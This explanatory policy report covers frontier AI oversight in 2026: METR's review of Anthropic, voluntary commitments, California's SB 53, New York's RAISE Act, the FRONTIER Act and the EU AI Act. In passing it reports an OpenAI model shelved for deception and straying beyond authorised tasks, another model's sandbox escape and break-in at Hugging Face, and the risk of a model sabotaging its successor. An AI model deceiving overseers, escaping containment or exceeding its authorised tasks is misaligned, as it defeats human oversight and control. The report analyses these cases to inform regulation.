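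METR also reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, and found that it understated how much AI had accelerated the company's research. In the published version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was slightly below a twofold acceleration. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above twofold. Using data in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

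The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not clearly false, but it made an uncertain estimate sound like a limit the company had not reached. Someone who read only the public report could not have noticed this.

The disagreement mattered in practice because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for acceleration. It based this on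 its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

The timing does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind, and METR had no power to make the company act. Still, the episode is good evidence that an evaluator can publicly contradict a company that gave it access, though weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a major product launch.

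### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

Like the accord, the commitments that the Biden administration obtained from leading AI developers in 2023 were voluntary. They included testing the safety and security of the developers' models, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026). Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in 2024. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed both the earlier commitments and the 2026 accord, while xAI signed only the accord.

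The 16 companies made eight commitments. They promised to test their models internally and externally, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and let outsiders report flaws. They also promised to help people identify AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to address major social problems.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) turned these promises into a detailed scoring guide and used it to score each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little above 50%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on that commitment, so the other five averaged about 54%.

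The study measured public evidence of compliance, so a company that scored zero might still have excellent security for its models and say little about it, partly to avoid helping thieves. There was no public evidence for about half of what the companies had promised. An outside auditor could supply some of the missing evidence by inspecting a company's security in private and publishing whether it met a stated standard.

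The study also shows the value of specific promises. A promise to "protect model weights" can mean almost anything, but if a company has to name its outside evaluator, anyone can check whether it has appointed one. Anthropic and OpenAI have named theirs. Anyone compiling a scorecard for the accord could start by asking the other four signatories who their evaluators are, when those evaluators last reported, and what the company changed as a result.

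OpenAI provided some evidence in favour of self-policing the day before the signing. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

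OpenAI seems to have taken its tests seriously in at least this case, since cancelling a release is expensive and no law required it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes further safeguards at each stage, including sandboxes during research and close monitoring of models that the company's own staff use. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, the same month.

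The decision is hard to reconcile with the New York Times report about ignored warnings, which appeared a day later. OpenAI may have become more careful after the summer's breaches, or it may act on some warnings but not others. To find out, its assessors would need results from the same tests for the shelved model and the models it released, and would need to check whether any released model had also fallen short.

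## State laws and bills in Congress

California law already required some of what the six companies promised in the White House Accord. Since January 2026, the state has required the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires an outside audit. Several bills in Congress would require outside testing or audits, and some would also displace the state laws.

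### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to perform that many.

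A frontier developer is anyone who trains such a model or starts to. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law covers catastrophic risks, where a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

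A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model is dangerous, reduces the danger, protects model weights from theft, and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

When a large frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

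These dates make SB 53 stricter than NIST's AI RMF, which sets no interval for reviews, but each developer still writes its own standard. If a company's framework promises four weeks of outside testing for biological risks before every release and the company releases a model after only one, the attorney general can sue it for breaking its own framework. A competitor whose framework says it uses outside testers "where appropriate" could release a similar model with no outside testing and probably break no rule. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

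### Incidents and enforcement in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. This summer's break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model would not count on either ground if nobody was hurt. It might count under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A company could reasonably conclude that it did not have to report a sandbox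 escape, even though a government would want that kind of early warning.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on its severity. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion, so bad publicity would probably matter more than the fine to the larger developer. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million late in the legislative process.

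Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, although any enforcement suit they led to would be public. The first official figures are due on 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin giving the legislature and governor a yearly report on incidents, with the companies' names removed. The attorney general must do the same for reports from whistleblowers.

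Whistleblowers are especially important because California has no auditor inside these companies. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Late amendments removed contractors from these protections, so outside staff hired to do a company's safety testing are not covered.

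### Why California dropped the audit

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026, to check whether they were complying with the act.

SB 1047 would have gone well beyond disclosure by requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill also included an audit, which suited these requirements because an outsider cannot tell from a published plan whether a company has met them. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not people used them for anything risky, and thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

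California Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended third-party assessments among other measures. In 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed them before passing the bill, leaving only the duties to describe the use of third parties and to disclose how far they were involved in each assessment.

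The concern about capacity was reasonable, but 2030 now looks too cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI were both using outside evaluators by the end of 2026. But these evaluators come from a handful of small organisations and might struggle to cover every large developer each year.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. She complained that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The final act closely follows California's SB 53 but has its own provisions on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California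 Makeover* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendments cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amendments also define large developers by revenue, as California does, instead of by computing power.

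| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Published framework | Yes, with a review at least yearly | Yes, closely following California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Generally 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
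| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Supervisor | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The most important difference between the New York and California laws may be the supervisor. New York's Department of Financial Services already regulates banks and insurers, and it can write rules under the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that developers will send their safety reports to a new office in the department, whereas the original bill would have sent them to the attorney general. California's emergency office mainly receives reports. A regulator that can write rules could in time make developers' promises more specific, but it would first need staff who understand frontier models.

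### How a federal standard can satisfy California's law

SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead of California's rules on reporting incidents. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is meant to deal with catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. If a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California will treat it as complying with the state's reporting rules.

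Suppose NIST published voluntary guidance that asked developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and California designated it. A developer that opted in would no longer have to report the same incidents to California, but if it missed the 72-hour deadline, it would violate California law and could face a fine. As with the safe harbor in Texas, a state law would give legal effect to voluntary federal guidance.

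This clause covers only incident reports, so a developer that followed every federal recommendation would still have to publish a framework and review it every year. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

### Federal bills with mandatory testing

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as code, training data and model weights. The government would decide who did the testing, so a developer could not choose a lenient evaluator.

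A developer that refused to take part could not release its model, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it did. A bad test result would not automatically block a release. The department would report the dangers it found to the developer and, within about a year, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The bill would make testing compulsory before setting an acceptable level of risk. That order makes sense if the early tests help Congress choose the level, but in the meantime a company could release a model that had done badly.

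The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356), which Democrats introduced in December 2025, addresses discrimination by algorithms that affect decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. The Congressional Research Service notes that the bill would require an evaluation before deployment. The developer would do a preliminary evaluation itself and, if this showed that harm was plausible, would have to hire an independent auditor for a full one. Companies using the system would have to assess its effects every year.

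The bill would bar auditors who had helped to build the system or had a financial interest in the company, but the company would still choose the auditor. The company would also have some control over whether an audit took place, because an optimistic developer could find no plausible harm in its own preliminary evaluation and so avoid an audit. Companies would have to act on the harms that auditors found, and the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and injured people could sue those that did not comply. The possibility of private lawsuits would make skipping an audit riskier than if only a busy federal agency could act.

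### The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to support it, the Institute for Law & AI reports.

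Under the draft, the Commerce Department's testing center would license private "independent verification organizations", or verifiers. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the verifier would check whether the developer followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would report to the center, which could revoke its license if the verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

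A company that broke the draft's transparency rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. Verifiers could refer other violations to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who had asked for referrals. The draft would also give the testing center a legal basis of its own and authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, ten times its current $10 million. Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

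In return, the draft would have, for three years, overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. States could still have regulated how people use AI and applied general laws on matters such as fraud. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft. It also reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would have overridden a California law requiring AI companies to disclose summaries of their training data.

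### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It keeps the idea of licensed verifiers but adds much more detail and divides developers by size.

The FRONTIER Act defines a large developer as one that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because the Act counts spending as well as revenue, it covers some developers whose revenue is too low for the main duties in California and New York to apply. For example, a laboratory that raised $3 billion from investors, spent most of it on training and earned $200 million would be exempt from those duties but would count as large under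 the Act.

Every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. Neither party could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get timely access to the records, staff and systems it needed. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules would cover much of what the White House Accord leaves out.

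Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely each is. For example, a model that would bring $20 billion in expected benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster passes, because the expected loss is $5 billion. If the chance is really 5%, the expected loss is $25 billion and the model fails.

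Nobody can yet measure such probabilities reliably, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. The standard also adds together benefits and harms that fall on different people. A developer's customers might get most of the $20 billion, while the disaster harms people who never used the model.

Verifiers would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information undermined an earlier conclusion. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or soften it. If a verifier reported a serious weakness on 1 June, the developer would have until 15 June to explain what it would do. The verifier would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. By 1 July, the developer would have to send the government a response that included the verifier's judgement, and publish a redacted version of the report.

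### Would the verifiers be independent?

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their verifiers from a government-controlled list. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license verifiers and require applicants to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another test reproduces a verifier's findings.

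Companies could still prefer verifiers with a reputation for leniency. The bill would counter this by requiring the under secretary to revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have inadequate precautions. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a suitable fix, which the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, perhaps too many.

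But the bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred. Someone whose relative was killed or seriously injured could sue only over wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Financial auditors face more legal risk than this. Some protection is probably necessary, since no small testing firm could insure against a $500 billion disaster, but a cap on damages would have left verifiers with more incentive to be careful.

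The system's political independence is weaker. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, and the bill doesn't give the under secretary a fixed term like the one that protects the head of GAO. GAO would report every year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the industry, which should help Congress notice if developers were capturing them. These reports might not reveal pressure from a commerce secretary who wanted a particular verifier licensed.

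### What would follow from failure

A bad report from a verifier would not automatically stop a model's release, and much of the pressure on the developer would come from publication. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as refusing access, failing to hire a verifier or leaving out a required report. Continuing with a weak safeguard is not a listed violation, although the under secretary's rules could set out when a developer has to correct a problem.

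The exception is an imminent catastrophic risk, which a verifier would have to report to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

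Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department restricted its models in June 2026 without publicly giving its reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. This clause would make another export control letter easier to challenge, but would not necessarily prevent one, because an administration could still claim to be acting on a different ground.

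The bill would also widen the definition of an incident to include loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Developers would have to report such a loss within 72 hours. Under that rule, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face breach was outside the law.

AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of frontier AI, had concerns about the first draft. In comments collected by Capitol Releases, its head of US policy, Nat Purser, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its narrower limits on state law.

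The House has made little progress on HB 9925, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor. By the end of that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs.

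### Attempts to displace state law

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle known as preemption. Republicans in Congress have tried several times to use it against state AI rules. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these rules as part of a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That November, Republican lawmakers were seeking support for another version, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt also failed.

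President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reports. In the order, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome state laws. He also threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

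The order cannot cancel a state law. The government would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution, for example by placing too heavy a burden on trade between states. This is difficult while Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can still discourage states from passing new laws.

In March 2026 the White House published its National Policy Framework for AI, a set of recommendations to Congress. In it, the White House asked for a national standard to replace burdensome state laws on AI development and opposed creating a new federal AI regulator. Like the AI Action Plan, the framework has no legal force of its own. The FRONTIER Act would set a national standard, but it would also give an under secretary substantial power over the largest developers, which is hard to reconcile with the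 White House's opposition to a new regulator.

The best argument for preemption is the cost of complying with up to 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and forms when a company sells one model in every state. This is a real problem for laws on matters like hiring, where states take different approaches. It is a smaller problem for laws on catastrophic risk, because New York rewrote its law to match California's and a developer can probably use largely the same framework in both states. A third state law could complicate this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill had passed in Illinois shortly before the June draft came out.

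Overriding these state laws without a replacement would remove the only binding US rules written for frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act would replace them and bar states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers on catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary of the bill lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

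This exchange looks good because the federal duties are stricter than California's, but it is risky because a weak federal enforcer could fail to enforce them. State attorneys general could partly solve this problem by suing under the federal law. However, a federal lawsuit would put a state's case over the same violations on hold, and an administration friendly to a developer could bring such a lawsuit and settle it cheaply.

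### Amodei and Sacks on federal regulation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for stronger federal powers in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", a November 2026 essay. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government authority to block risky training. He also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

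The proposed wait addresses the problem METR studied at Anthropic, where AI was speeding up AI research. If a developer finished a model capable of this on 1 March, a 75-day wait would keep it out of the company's research until 15 May. Evaluators could use that time to look for signs that the model might sabotage or secretly influence its successor. A review just before public release could come months too late, after the company had already used the model in its research.

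Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report of December 2026. The term usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies can benefit from strict rules because compliance takes a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while one with $500 million would spend 4%. Anthropic has a further advantage because METR's evaluators already work in its offices.

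The details of a law can reduce the danger that regulation sought by a market leader will favour that company, though it is reasonable to be suspicious of such requests. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so a startup would not have to hire a licensed verifier. The 60-to-90-day wait would probably also disadvantage the leading developers most, since a company a few months behind could use the time to catch up.

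The charge of regulatory capture applies at least as well to the secret framework under Executive Order 14409, since the government showed the draft to leading developers. A law with published criteria would give smaller companies a fairer chance to object.

The power to block training is the hardest part to get right. An official would have to judge the danger of a model that does not yet exist, and could use the power to punish a company the president disliked. Anthropic's experience in June makes such punishment a realistic concern. But if the government can act only after training, it could be too late if the model escapes during testing or someone steals it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already cover development, and their written findings, expiry dates and court review would be useful limits on any power to block training.

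### What the November elections changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the change in control won't end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Any new statute needs President Trump's signature, including one that requires audits, creates licensed verifiers, gives the testing center a permanent legal basis or overrides state law. Congress can override his veto only with two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The FRONTIER Act and the other pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

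Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto creates a chance for light regulation that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation. A bargain seems possible, because the president wants to replace state laws and many Democrats want mandatory safety rules. The FRONTIER Act already combines the two. Democrats have less reason to accept a weak version now, since doing nothing would leave the laws in California and New York in place.

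The new majorities do not need the president's approval to hold committee hearings, issue subpoenas or ask GAO to examine an agency. In the summer, Democrats could only request information by letter. Committees could now demand the text of the secret testing framework, or call officials to explain why the testing center stopped publishing reports. The administration could fight a subpoena in court, perhaps for longer than the two years before the next elections.

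## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a single law that binds private companies and public bodies in all 27 member countries. It also applies to American companies that sell AI there. One part of the Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, which do sensitive work such as screening job applicants or helping doctors diagnose disease. Another covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on the makers of the most powerful ones. Both parts require some of what NIST's AI RMF only recommends, but most makers of high-risk systems still assess their own systems.

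The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The Act imposes few or no requirements on most everyday AI, such as spam filters.

### The timetable after the 2026 changes

In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They explained that technical standards were late and that member countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules would have applied.

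| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (previously 2 August 2026) |
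| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (previously 2 August 2027) |

The delay does not change the dates for general-purpose models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act.

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that sells the first copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason not to update old software, although most AI products probably change too often to benefit for long.

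### Which systems are high-risk

AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU law, or is such a product itself. Software that guides a surgical robot is an example. AI is also high-risk if it is used in one of eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

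The maker of a system in a listed area can exempt it from the high-risk rules by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow clerical task. Before selling the system, the maker must write down its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database. A system in a listed area that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption is narrower than the one for US federal agencies, whose "principal basis" test can exempt a tool that ranks people.

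### Who does the conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who performs it for the listed uses, and the 2026 amendments restate the rule for products.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| The seven listed areas other than biometrics | The maker |
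| Biometrics, if the maker fully applied official EU standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers |
| Other high-risk biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the existing product law requires, often a notified body |

A notified body is an organisation, often a private testing firm, that a national authority has approved to assess products. It examines the maker's technical documentation and quality management system, meaning the maker's procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Its certificates last at most four years for biometrics and five for regulated products, so these makers face periodic outside review.

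The maker normally chooses the notified body and pays it. If the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public supervisor does the assessment instead. The 2026 amendments added another exception for systems that the Commission supervises. For these, the Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw the work if the body does it badly, but the maker still pays.

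Medical software in Europe therefore often goes to a notified body, while in the US it would go to the FDA. The amendments also took machinery out of the Act's main rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

### A hiring tool, from classification to market

A software company in Lyon that wanted to sell supermarkets and warehouses a tool for scoring CVs could not claim the exemption, because the Commission lists CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI and scoring people's work histories is profiling. A tool that only converted CVs into a standard format might qualify.

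The company starts with risk management, which it must continue for as long as the tool is in use. It considers who could be harmed and finds that the tool could mark down people who took time off to raise children. Article 9 of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX, requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the company must set its pass mark before testing. It decides that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 5% of qualified applicants, and that this error rate may differ by no more than two percentage points between men and women.

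It then runs the tool on the applications of 500 men and 500 women whom experienced recruiters judged to be qualified. The tool wrongly rejects 20 of the men (4%) and 45 of the women (9%). The overall rate is 6.5% and the gap is 5 points, so the tool fails on both measures. The developers find that it penalises career breaks and retrain it. On 1,000 new applications, again split equally between men and women, it wrongly rejects 18 men and 24 women. The overall rate is now 4.2% and the gap is 1.2 points, so the tool passes.

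The company chose these limits itself. If it had allowed a 10% error rate and set no limit on the gap, the first version would have passed. The Act requires thresholds to suit the system's purpose, so an authority could later object to a lax one, but the Act gives no number to compare it with.

Testing for ethnic bias is harder because EU privacy law restricts the use of data about ethnicity. The 2026 amendments restate when a company may use such data to find and correct bias. The company may do so only if no other data would be good enough, and it must delete the ethnicity data afterwards.

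The company next writes its technical documentation, which covers the tool's purpose, design, training data, test results, human oversight and monitoring plan. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

The company then assesses itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, it checks its own quality management system and its design and development process, and compares the documentation with the legal requirements. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the tool. It can start selling the tool the next day without anyone outside the company having seen the tests.

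The Act does not bar the employees who built the tool from doing this assessment. OMB's rules for US agencies are stricter on this point.

### Monitoring after sale

Once the tool is on sale, the company must collect and analyse data about its performance for as long as it is in use. Springlex's *Article 72* describes this duty as active and systematic, so the company cannot just wait for complaints. Suppose a supermarket chain finds after ten months that the tool rejects qualified applicants over 55 twice as often as younger ones. The company must investigate and correct the fault. If the tool has broken discrimination law, the company generally has 15 days to report it to the national authority as a serious incident.

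That authority can demand the documentation, order changes or remove the tool from the market. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones.

The Act sets no fixed interval for repeating a self-assessment, but a substantial modification requires a new one. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker planned and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly, except that the FDA approves the plan first, whereas the hiring tool's maker approves its own plan.

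### General-purpose models and the compute threshold

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can contest this by arguing that unusual characteristics make its model safe, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

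A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and is over the threshold. One with 70 billion parameters and the same data needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ and is under it. Neither would count as a frontier model in California, where the threshold is ten times higher.

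Developers can easily estimate training compute before they train a model, so the Act can require early notice. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. But compute is a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. The Commission can revise the threshold as the technology changes.

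Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* shows that the duty to assess risks covers a model's development as well as its sale and use.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how many tests a developer must run or who should run them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives much more detail. A developer that has not signed the code must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties, and can expect more requests for information, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026).

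Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same legal duties as the other companies, so its refusal mainly affects how it has to prove compliance.

The safety chapter requires a signatory to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. A signatory may skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It may also skip it if it tried early to find qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

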